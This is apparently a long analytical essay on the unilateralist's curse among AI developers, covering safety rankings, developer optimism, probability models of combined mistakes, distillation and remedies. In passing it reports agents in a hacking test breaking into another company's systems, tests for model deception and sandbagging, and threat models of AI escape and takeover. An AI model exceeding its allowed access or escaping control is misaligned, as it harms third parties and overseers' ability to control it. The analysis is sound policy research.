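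Adding this fact to the grades would undo much of the ranking. If there were a seventh domain for restraint in pursuing new capabilities, and those four companies all got the same low grade in it while the other five all got the same higher one, no company in either group could dominate a company in the other. The number of comparable pairs would fall from 31 to 13, and Mistral would no longer be last or joint last in every domain.

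The assessment by Stelling and colleagues gives a less complete ranking, even for safety practices. They scored the twelve companies' policies on identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. On their percentage scores, 33 of the 66 pairs are comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI are again incomparable at the top. No single company is the weakest, because Cohere, Magic, Naver and xAI do not dominate any company and are incomparable with one another.

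The two assessments also disagree about Meta. Stelling and colleagues score it one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the *AI Safety Index* puts it well below. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments, whereas other assessments also count things like published safety research. They assessed Anthropic's policy before the company revised it in 2026, so some of their scores are out of date.

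Tests of the models themselves leave almost every pair without a clear order. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports how 14 models scored on nine tests for serious risks such as deception, manipulation and deliberately doing badly on evaluations. No model had the sole best score on more than two tests, although OpenAI's GPT-4o also tied for first on two others. One model did at least as well as the other on every test in only two of the 91 pairs. GPT-4o did so against Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so against InternLM3 8B, a small Chinese model.

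Which model has the highest average score depends heavily on which tests are included. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest average, 74.9%, even though it tied for last on manipulation with a safety rate of 1.1%. Without WMDP, a test for hazardous knowledge, Kimi would fall to fourth and GPT-4o would come first.

The contrast with the *AI Safety Index* probably arises because good company practices tend to occur together. A company with a large safety team can test its models, publish its policies and protect whistleblowers. But training a model not to deceive people may do nothing to stop it from manipulating them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety on one test does not guarantee safety on another.

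Permissiveness may be closer to the second case. A company can train very large models without releasing them, and it has commercial and safety reasons to keep a powerful model closed. Even a careful permissiveness score would therefore probably depend on how heavily it weights compute relative to release.

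## Whether "the most optimistic developer" picks anyone out

Even if nobody can rank developers by their actions, it might be possible to rank them by their beliefs. The unilateralist's curse concerns beliefs, because whoever thinks a step is most valuable decides for everyone. People who apply this reasoning to AI often seem to have the least careful developer in mind. Anthropic warns that if one company paused, those with "the weakest protections" would set the pace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI development may be subject to the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". Neither phrase mentions optimism, and the developers they describe may not be the most optimistic.

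### Optimism and four things that resemble it

Anthropic's phrase concerns what developers do. A developer might have weak protections because it believes AI is safe, because it is short of money, or because it doesn't care. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was warning about had not yet arisen, but was likely enough to prepare for.

In one passage, Rendall and colleagues discuss responsible actors who disagree about what is safe, an actor with malevolent intent, and an actor that fails to control a superintelligence, perhaps because it was careless. The curse describes the first case. A malevolent actor could cause a catastrophe, but not through the curse, which involves only actors who want what is good for the world.

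Phrases like "the most optimistic developer" can refer to a developer's optimism, its risk tolerance or its permissiveness. They can also refer to its potential private gain, such as revenue or market share, or to its means (the chips, money, staff and legal permission it needs to act).

Here is an invented example of four developers that are each considering a larger training run:

| Developer | Expected benefit to the world | Expected harm | Harm accepted per unit of benefit | Private gain | Has enough chips | Goes ahead |
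|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | 3 | 1 | None | Yes | Yes |
| K | 3 | 5 | 2 | None | Yes | Yes |
| L | 3 | 5 | 1 | Large | Yes | Yes |
| M | 6 | 2 | 1 | None | No | No |

J goes ahead because it expects more benefit than harm. K expects more harm than benefit but tolerates that and goes ahead. L shares K's beliefs and would hold back if it cared only about the world, but it goes ahead because the profit is large enough. M puts the highest value on the run, at +4, and is the only one that doesn't go ahead. Export controls on chips may put some Chinese developers in M's position.

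J, K and L are equally permissive, but only J fits the model of the curse. Better evidence that the run is harmful might stop J, but K and L already expect it to do more harm than good.

Even as a claim about conduct, "the weakest protections" makes sense only if protections can be ranked on a single scale. Anthropic makes two promises about keeping up with rivals, and only the second depends on such a ranking. Under the first, if a competitor introduces a single safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's and no more expensive, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Under the second, if all competitors with models that can automate AI research have shown that they can contain catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their "overall risk reduction posture" and delay its own work until it does.

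Two safeguards of the same kind are fairly easy to compare, but comparing companies' overall postures is harder because it may mean weighing one company's better security against another's better filters. The promise with the more serious consequence depends on this harder comparison.

### An estimate for each action

In the basic model of the curse, each actor estimates the value of one initiative. AI developers have many possible actions, so each developer has many estimates. Let V_i(a) be developer i's estimate of how much better or worse the world would be if action a went ahead. Unless there is a tie, one developer has the highest estimate for a given action, so "the developer most optimistic about a" refers to someone.

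Without a particular action, the phrase may refer to nobody. Suppose two developers have these estimates:

| Developer | A larger training run | Publishing open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +2 |

Developer A is the most optimistic about the larger training run, and developer B is the most optimistic about publishing weights. If each does whatever it thinks is good for the world, A trains the larger model and B publishes weights. Which of them is more optimistic therefore depends on the action being considered.

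These estimates, unlike positions on the five dimensions, all have the same unit, so we could add them up, but the total plays no part in either developer's decisions. A and B would tie at +1. If A valued the larger run at +3 instead, its total would be higher than B's, but B would still be the one that published weights. The total also depends on how someone lists the actions. If publishing a large model and publishing a small one counted as two actions, with the same estimates for each, B's total would rise from +1 to +3 and A's would fall from +2 to +1.

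The curse depends on how much value a developer puts on a particular action, not on how hopeful it is in general. General hopefulness does have a single scale, such as the probability that the arrival of advanced AI goes well, and the most hopeful developer could be called the most optimistic. But a more hopeful developer may value the action less. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 90% chance that things go well, whether or not it trains a larger model. Another puts the chance at 50%, rising to 60% if it trains one. The second developer is much less hopeful, but it puts a higher value on the training run.

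Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to reason somewhat like the second developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. On this view, being worried about AI is a reason to build it. He admits that there is a tension, because a company that leads has more influence on the others but also accelerates the whole field.

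If it matters who acts, a larger run by Anthropic and a larger run by Meta are separate actions, and each company may well value its own run more highly. Each would then be the most optimistic about its own run, but not about larger runs in general.

### When one ranking returns

There is a condition under which "the most optimistic developer" refers to the same developer for every action. It holds if each developer has a single error that shifts all its estimates equally:

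V_i(a) = V*(a) + e_i,

where V*(a) is the true value of the action and e_i is the developer's error. The gap between developers i and j is then e_i − e_j for every action, so whichever is more optimistic about one action is more optimistic about all of them.

Suppose three actions have true values of +1, −1 and −2. A developer that estimates these values correctly takes only the first action. One that overestimates each value by 1.5 takes the first two, and one that overestimates each by 2.5 takes all three. If developers acted only on their estimates, the most optimistic one would take every action that any of the others took.

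The leading developers did not behave this way in 2026. OpenAI probably used the most computing power, but Meta published the weights of a leading open model. This doesn't rule out a single error, however, because developers' means and private gain also affect what they do.

It is more realistic to give each developer a general error and an additional error for each action:

V_i(a) = V*(a) + g_i + s_i(a).

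The general error g_i could come from an overall view of how dangerous AI is, and the specific error s_i(a) from a mistake about one action, such as overrating the filters on a released model. The gap between two developers now varies by action. Let r be the correlation between their gaps on two different actions. If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the specific errors have equal variance, r is the share of the variance in each gap that comes from the general errors.

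The probability that the two developers rank the same way on both actions is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The same formula gave the chance that two developers are comparable on two dimensions, but here it applies to beliefs. If each gap is measured in units of its standard deviation, the first can be written as X and the second as rX + √(1 − r²)Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin in the plane. The two gaps have opposite signs in two wedges of the plane, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

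The table also shows how often the same developer, out of three, would be the most optimistic about both actions.

| r | Spread of general errors compared with specific ones | Two developers rank the same way | Same one of three is most optimistic about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No general errors | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | Equal | 67% | 53% |
| 0.9 | Three times as large | 86% | 79% |

When the general and specific errors are equally spread, the most optimistic of three developers changes from one action to the other almost half the time. Even at r = 0.9, about one pair of developers in seven would switch places. Reducing that to one in twenty would require the general errors to be about nine times as widely spread as the specific ones. A consistent ranking becomes rarer with more actions. With five actions and an r of 0.5, the same developer in a pair would be more optimistic about all five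 only a third of the time.

### How large the general error is

Some beliefs probably do affect a developer's estimate of nearly every action. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control has a reason to favour larger training runs, wider release and more autonomy. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Those people were presumably more optimistic than Anthropic about almost every action.

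Hiring can also spread a general view throughout a company. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If cautious people prefer to work for one company, that company should rate many actions lower than its rivals do.

Worried people also leave AI companies. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who warned in September 2026 that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Departures like his may make the remaining staff more optimistic on average, but if every company loses its most worried people at the same rate, the gaps between companies stay the same.

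On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A view that all developers share shifts all their estimates together and doesn't change the gaps between them, so these endorsements aren't evidence that general views about danger dominate. If the four leaders really do agree about how dangerous AI is, their general errors are nearly the same, so r is low. Which of them is the most optimistic about a particular action would then depend mainly on specific errors.

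They may agree less than they appear to, though. Berkowitz doubts that they mean the same thing by "slow", and people with very different estimates can all endorse the same essay.

Developers also worry about different threats, which is a reason to expect large specific errors. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic revised its list of catastrophic risks in February 2026. Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, and dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. It did not explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophe.

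Each threat matters more for some actions than for others. A developer worried about weapons has a reason to restrict who can use its models, while one worried about sabotage has a reason to limit the autonomy of models inside the company, even if nobody outside ever uses them. Two developers could therefore be equally worried overall and still disagree about which action is most dangerous.

A single belief can raise one estimate and lower another. Meta's chief executive argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Anyone who thinks this is the main danger will value open weights more and a rival's large closed model less. Fear of authoritarian governments might have the opposite effect, because those governments can download open weights too. Beliefs like these would make r negative. At r = −0.5, two developers would rank in the same order on both actions only a third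 of the time.

The size of r must also depend on which two actions are compared. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models two ways of releasing the same AI model. A public release gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, while an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind. In simulations that varied the uncertain assumptions 150 times for each new model, the early release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. The percentage was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest jump in attacking ability.

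A developer could reasonably value the early release of such a model at +1 and the public release at −1. But its errors about the two are probably closely related, because both values depend on how much the model would help an attacker. Errors about a larger training run and about open weights have less in common.

Business models could push these estimates further apart, because people may find it easier to believe that an action is good for the world when they also profit from it. A company that sells access to its models can profit from a larger training run and would lose customers by giving the weights away. A company that makes its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising, has less to lose from publishing the weights.

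Measuring r would require each developer's estimates for several actions. Anthropic has committed to publishing something close to this in risk reports that assess how much risk remains from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. But r describes differences between developers, so one company's figures are not enough.

I suspect r is high in a group that includes people who dismiss the risks altogether, and much lower among the leading US developers, whose chief executives all say they take the risks seriously.

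### Why actions do not reveal optimism

Since developers rarely publish their estimates, people try to infer them from what developers do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded to the September statements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they really wanted favourable regulation or votes. But a company might have several reasons to continue work it believed was dangerous, even though stopping would seem the natural response.

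In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Anthropic continued to build more capable models. The only step in his plan that Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The slowdown itself depended on coordination with other companies and governments. His reasons for continuing to build are the benefits of AI and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian powers.

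Amodei's position is consistent if slowing down alone and slowing down together are different actions. A developer can value a joint slowdown at +3 and a solitary one at −1, because its rivals would carry on if it stopped alone. Its refusal to stop alone shows only the second value. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he is apparently optimistic about careful development but pessimistic about the race.

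The same distinction affects how a developer describes its own models. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk from other companies' models. A company could therefore consider a model dangerous and still release it, because it thinks the world would be about as dangerous without it.

Fear of coming second can make a developer act even if it sees no benefit to the world. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this happens when a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first of two developers to deploy a powerful system gains 10 and the second gains nothing, while deployment by either means an expected loss of 20 for both. If a developer is sure its rival will deploy, going first leaves it with 10 − 20 = −10,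 and waiting leaves it with −20. It therefore goes first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision. The choice is then between −190 and −200, and the expected loss from the catastrophe cancels out because both options include it. But in the paper's full model, which also covers the timing of deployment, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which developers go ahead at an expected loss.

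This result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, the developer would get 0 instead of −10. The paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. In both models, however, a developer may deploy a system without thinking that it will do any good.

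Private gain is a simpler explanation for the same behaviour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, newly profitable and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. A company can believe the race is dangerous and still want to win it. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

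Statements are not a much better guide than actions. Berkowitz suggests that calling for restraint may help companies avoid harsher regulation. Even a company's technical judgments can be affected by their consequences. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring a model dangerously capable could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund describe this as an incentive not to make the declaration. They welcome the new policy's greater openness, but think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

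A developer's actions still provide some evidence about its beliefs. Suppose half of all developers think a certain action would be good for the world, and 90% of them take it. The other half think it would be harmful, but 60% of them take it anyway, out of fear or for profit. A developer that takes the action then has a 60% chance of believing it is good, only slightly more than the initial 50%. If only 10% of those that think it harmful took it, the chance would be 90%.

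Holding back is more informative in this example. If a developer doesn't take the action, there is only a 20% chance that it believes in it, because most of the pressures favour going ahead. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, when the company could have sold it, is therefore probably better evidence of what it believed than its decision in June to sell Fable 5.

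## How mixed profiles change the chance that someone goes too far

If five developers each have a 15.9% chance of misjudging a harmful step and taking it, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 57.8%. Now suppose there are two steps, training a very capable model and publishing a model's weights, and each developer has a 15.9% chance of taking each one by mistake. A developer that takes a step by mistake oversteps on that dimension. The chance of harm may be higher or lower than 57.8%, depending on which combination of mistakes is dangerous.

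### Three ways for mistakes to combine

Let N be the number of developers, D the number of dimensions and p the chance that a given developer oversteps on a given dimension. Assume that errors are independent across developers and dimensions.

If any single overstep does the harm, the world is safe only when all N × D decisions are right. The chance of harm is

1 − (1 − p)^(ND).

With five developers and two dimensions there are ten decisions, and the chance is 82.2%.

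The harm might instead require one developer to overstep on every dimension. A given developer does this with probability p^D, which is 2.5% for two dimensions, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p^D)^N,

or 12.0% for five developers.

Finally, different developers might each supply one part. Somebody must overstep on each dimension, but it need not be the same developer. For each dimension the chance that somebody does is 57.8%, so the chance that it happens on both is

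(1 − (1 − p)^N)^D,

or 33.5%. The table gives the results for two dimensions and other numbers of developers.

| Developers | Either overstep is enough | One developer must make both | Different developers can each make one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 12.0% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 22.5% | 67.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 39.9% | 93.8% |

More dimensions push the three results further apart. With five developers and five dimensions they are 98.7%, 0.05% and 6.5%.

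These figures assume that a developer's errors about the two steps are independent. If instead a developer that misjudges one step always misjudges the other, each developer in effect makes only one decision, and the chance of harm is 57.8% in all three cases. Developers can then be put in a single ranking by optimism, so comparing the three results with 57.8% shows the effect of mixed profiles.

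Mixed profiles do not change the average number of oversteps, which is about 1.6 in ten decisions with or without them. If errors are perfectly correlated, any developer that oversteps does so twice. Independent errors spread the oversteps across developers, so at least one overstep is more likely, but any developer is less likely to overstep twice.

| Correlation between a developer's two errors | Either overstep is enough | One developer must make both | Different developers can each make one |
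|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 12.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% | 27.6% | 38.7% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The top two rows probably describe the leading US developers better than the bottom one does, because the correlation among these developers is likely to be fairly low.

### Dangers that need only one mistake

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable damage. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, or a small group might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A country might start a war to stop a rival from building such systems. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a good reason to dismiss one gives little reason to dismiss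 the others.

The risks of takeover and misuse also depend on different choices by developers. A developer that is cautious about release could still have a takeover begin inside the company, and one that uses a modest amount of training compute could still publish a model that criminals misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This is far from a catastrophe, but it did not require anyone to go too far on training compute.

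For separate dangers like these, mixed profiles make the curse worse. Suppose one developer is reckless about training and careful about release, and another is the reverse. The world then faces both dangers, even though neither developer looks especially reckless overall.

The true figure could even be above 82.2%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that the risks may be negatively related, because evidence that AI will not take over could make misuse more likely. A developer that wrongly dismissed takeover would have a reason to worry more about misuse, so its two errors would tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors were exact opposites, the chance of harm would be 85.2%.

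Ten decisions is also a low count, since each developer could make a mistake with every new model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the same danger can return at later stages of development, because even if a first system is safe, a more powerful successor might not be.

### One developer going too far twice

An AI agent can escape its developer's control only if it is capable enough to do so and has enough freedom to try. If one company trains very capable models but reviews every action before allowing it, and another lets weak agents run unsupervised, neither is in much danger of an escape. An escape requires the same company to go too far on both capability and freedom, so mixed profiles reduce the chance of one, from 57.8% to 12.0% if the errors are independent.

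These two choices are unlikely to be independent, though, because a more capable model gives its developer more reason to stop supervising it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on designing proteins for possible drugs. With the right software but no human help, the model matched or beat skilled people. It chose where on the target a protein should bind, ran the design tools and recovered from its failures. It produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets.

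In the July incident at OpenAI, agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. That incident also involved strong capabilities and considerable freedom at a single developer. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the chance of harm to 27.6%, still less than half of what it would be if the same developers were the most optimistic about everything.

This protection disappears if someone else can make the mistake the developer avoided. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights may run its own agents cautiously, while a stranger gives the same model full access to a computer.

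### Capability that one developer builds and another spreads

Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the ordinary curse, in which the magazine was the only actor that thought publication worthwhile. It also shows how mixed profiles can combine, since the governments that had gone furthest in building the weapon were very cautious about sharing it, while the magazine was willing to publish but could build nothing.

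With AI, one company might train a dangerous model and keep it closed, and another might copy enough of its abilities to publish something similar. Call t the chance that capability passes from the first to the second. If it never passes, one developer must make both mistakes, and the chance of harm is 12.0%. If it always passes, the chance is 33.5%. In between it is

12.0% + t × 21.5%,

which gives 22.7% when t is one half. When t is 1, in nearly two-thirds of the cases where harm occurs, no single developer has overstepped on both dimensions. Looking for the most reckless developer would miss those cases.

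The main way to copy a closed model through ordinary access is distillation, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its most distinctive abilities, including coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic thinks that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their developers publish the weights.

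Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it sells the model and supports the export controls that distillation helps Chinese companies get around. But Chinese documents also describe the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

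According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced chips. A US official said that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Events in November 2026 suggest that distillation matters and that developers can make it harder. Z.ai had planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai was relying on capability from other developers' models, and the American companies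 had lowered t. But in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. Z.ai says it performs as well as models about the size of GLM-5.5.

The time open models take to match closed ones, by whatever method, is another way to estimate how far capability spreads. Epoch AI put the average delay at around three months in October 2025, and at four months for models released from January to May 2026. The delay seems to be longer for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven. Closed developers had limited who could use their strongest hacking abilities, which may have left rivals less to copy, but the measurements also differ in date and method.

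These delays do not show that open developers copied anything. If they reached the same level entirely on their own, they went too far on both dimensions themselves, and the leading company's decision to keep its model closed made little difference. More likely, they combined copying with their own work. Either way, keeping a model closed seems to delay public access to a dangerous ability by months rather than years. That may be long enough to fix vulnerable software, but it is probably too short for slower changes such as new laws.

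A determined government could steal the weights instead of waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which AI companies were generally thought to reach level two or three in 2025. Only level five protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

### Fewer developers can train than can publish

The calculation so far has used the same five developers for both steps, but the number of developers who can take each step is different. Very few can afford the largest training runs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first project to build superintelligence would need so many resources that only wealthy states that control data centres and chip factories could attempt it. Export controls reduce the number further. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually has a major release every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year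 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

By contrast, almost anyone with a model can publish it. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language. Neither organization asked anyone's permission. These models are presumably harmless, so fewer developers are in a position to release a dangerous one, but they can still outnumber those able to train at the frontier.

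Suppose four developers can afford the largest training runs, 20 could publish the weights of a strong model, and the two steps that lead to harm can come from different developers. The chance that at least one developer goes too far is 49.9% for training and 96.8% for publishing. If capability always passes from those who train to those who publish, the chance of harm is the product, 48.3%. Adding more publishers could never raise it above 49.9%. Halving the number of publishers to 10 would lower it only to 41.0%, while halving the number of developers that can train to two would lower it to 28.3%.

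Once somebody has trained the dangerous model, however, the first part of the harm is certain, and there is a 96.8% chance that one of the 20 publishes something like it. A figure calculated before the training run is therefore a poor guide to whether to release the model.

The number of developers able to train a model of a given ability also grows. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, though it labels this figure speculative. About six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities but took about 1% as many operations to train. Dozens of companies may soon be able to reach a level of ability that only a few could afford at first.

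A rational developer should therefore correct for the curse separately at each step. In the simple setting described earlier, the best threshold is 1 when four actors could take the step and, by the same method, about 1.84 when 20 could. A developer whose estimate was 1.5 should go ahead with a training run that only three others could afford, but should not publish weights if 19 others could have done so and held back.

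Counting the others is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the means to take a step only because they judged it harmful long ago. Counting only those able to act today leaves out these actors, whose judgment is also evidence against going ahead. A developer also may not know who else has a comparable model, particularly if the others keep theirs secret.

### When the first to act had other reasons

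The correction also assumes that whoever acts first does so because its estimate was the highest, but a developer might act first because it had more to gain. Auctions have the same complication. The winner's curse concerns an object with a common value, but Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, observe that most real auctions involve private values as well. For example, companies bidding for a licence to operate in a new market all face the same uncertain demand, but some have lower costs than others.

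In the model, each of n bidders has an estimate v of the common value and a private cost c. The true common value is the average of all the estimates, so a bidder's own estimate contributes only v/n. Each bid depends on v/n − c, and the bidder with the highest v/n − c wins. The winner may have won because she was too optimistic about demand or simply because her costs are low.

How much we can learn from a bidder's victory depends on how uncertain the common value is. If all n bidders have nearly the same estimate, the one with the lowest cost wins. As the estimates spread out, that bidder's chance of winning falls towards 1/n, and the outcome depends increasingly on who made the most optimistic guess.

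Goeree and Offerman also remark that there is no natural way to order bidders who have two pieces of information. In one of their two-bidder examples, a bidder who values the object at about 400 and has costs of about 100 bids on a combined figure of just under 100. A bidder who values it at only about 200 but has almost no costs has a combined figure of just over 100, which is higher even though this bidder is much less optimistic about the common value. They rule out such cases by assuming that costs and estimates are each spread more regularly, without separate clusters, so that a higher combined figure means a higher estimate on average. That assumption may fail for AI developers if they form clusters, with some selling access to models and others earning their money elsewhere.

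By the same reasoning, acting first is weaker evidence that a developer's estimate was too high. If five developers differ only in their errors, which are standard normal, the first to act has an average error of 1.16. Now suppose each developer adds a private benefit to its estimate, and the one with the highest total acts first. If private benefits vary as much as errors do, the total varies √2 times as much, so the highest of five averages about 1.64. Half of that comes from error, so the first developer's average error is 0.82. If private benefits vary three times as much as errors, that average error is only 0.37.

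Meta has less to lose from open weights than companies that sell access to their models. Its release of Muse Spark Open is therefore only weak evidence that it overrated the benefits to the world, and its rivals' decision to keep their weights closed is only weak evidence that they think publication is harmful. A developer that learns less from the others' restraint should raise its own threshold for publishing by less.

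In an auction, the winner's low costs are a real gain, but a developer's private profit doesn't make the step safer or help the people a model harms. If private benefits in the example above average zero and vary as much as the errors do, each developer's chance of taking a harmful step worth −1 rises from 15.9% to 24.0%. With five developers, the chance that at least one takes it rises from 57.8% to 74.6%.

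People seem to handle this mixture better than they handle the winner's curse. For *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, Offerman and Goeree (2002) ran laboratory auctions with real money. Some bidders fell for the curse, but they weighted private and common information roughly as rational bidders would.

### Good steps also need someone to take them

Critics of the whole argument point out that good steps also depend on someone being willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people who might act alone already face enough resistance, such as the wish to conform and the threat of punishment, and that a rule against acting alone would add to it.

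Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. They give three replies. People may remember the times when acting alone succeeded and forget the times when it failed. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. Humanity may also have been lucky. If the many successes of science all depended on whether new knowledge is good for people on the whole, they amount to a single bet that happened to pay off.

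Readers of the essay argued that new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects, so a good historical record is less reassuring than it was. They also argued that the model assumes everyone wants the common good, which may not have been true of the Church or of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret. If people hold back for selfish reasons, their restraint is weak evidence that a step is harmful.

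Mixed profiles strengthen the objection in one respect. In this example, four developers each use a threshold of 1, which is best for a single step. The table compares that threshold with no correction when two steps are each worth −1 or each worth +1. Good and bad results require the same combination of steps.

| What it takes for the result to occur | Bad result occurs, uncorrected | Bad result occurs, corrected | Good result missed, uncorrected | Good result missed, corrected |
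|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone takes either step | 74.9% | 16.8% | Almost never | 0.4% |
| One developer takes both | 9.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 31.6% |
| Different developers can each take one | 24.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

When either step is enough, correcting for the curse prevents a lot of harm and gives up almost no benefit. When one developer must take both steps, the correction does more damage than the curse. Each developer takes a good step only half the time and both good steps only a quarter of the time, so in nearly a third of cases none of the four takes both. If good and bad results are equally common and equally large, the developers would do better to ignore the curse. They should therefore consider how each step combines with others as well as how many developers could take it.

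The pressures against acting alone also differ between dimensions. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists now face little such pressure, because they win honours and prizes for being first. Similarly, AI companies that train the most capable model can win customers and investors, so there is little reason to think they are too timid about training. Companies that sell access to their models usually lose revenue if they publish their best model's weights, which already discourages them from doing so. The objection is therefore more convincing for open weights than for large training runs, although a mistake with open weights is harder to undo.

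## What mixed profiles do to the proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies for the unilateralist's curse: actors can share what they know, correct their own estimates or defer to the group. They designed these remedies for a single yes-or-no decision, but AI developers face several decisions at once, which makes every remedy harder to apply. Deferring to the group is affected most, because developers who vote on each decision separately can approve a combination that all of them would reject.

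### Sharing information and correcting estimates

Pooling evidence should help more when developers have mixed profiles, because they learn different things. A company that hosts its models can see how people try to misuse them, while one that publishes weights sees little of what happens to the copies. A company with very capable agents learns how they behave without supervision, which a company with weaker agents cannot learn from its own work.

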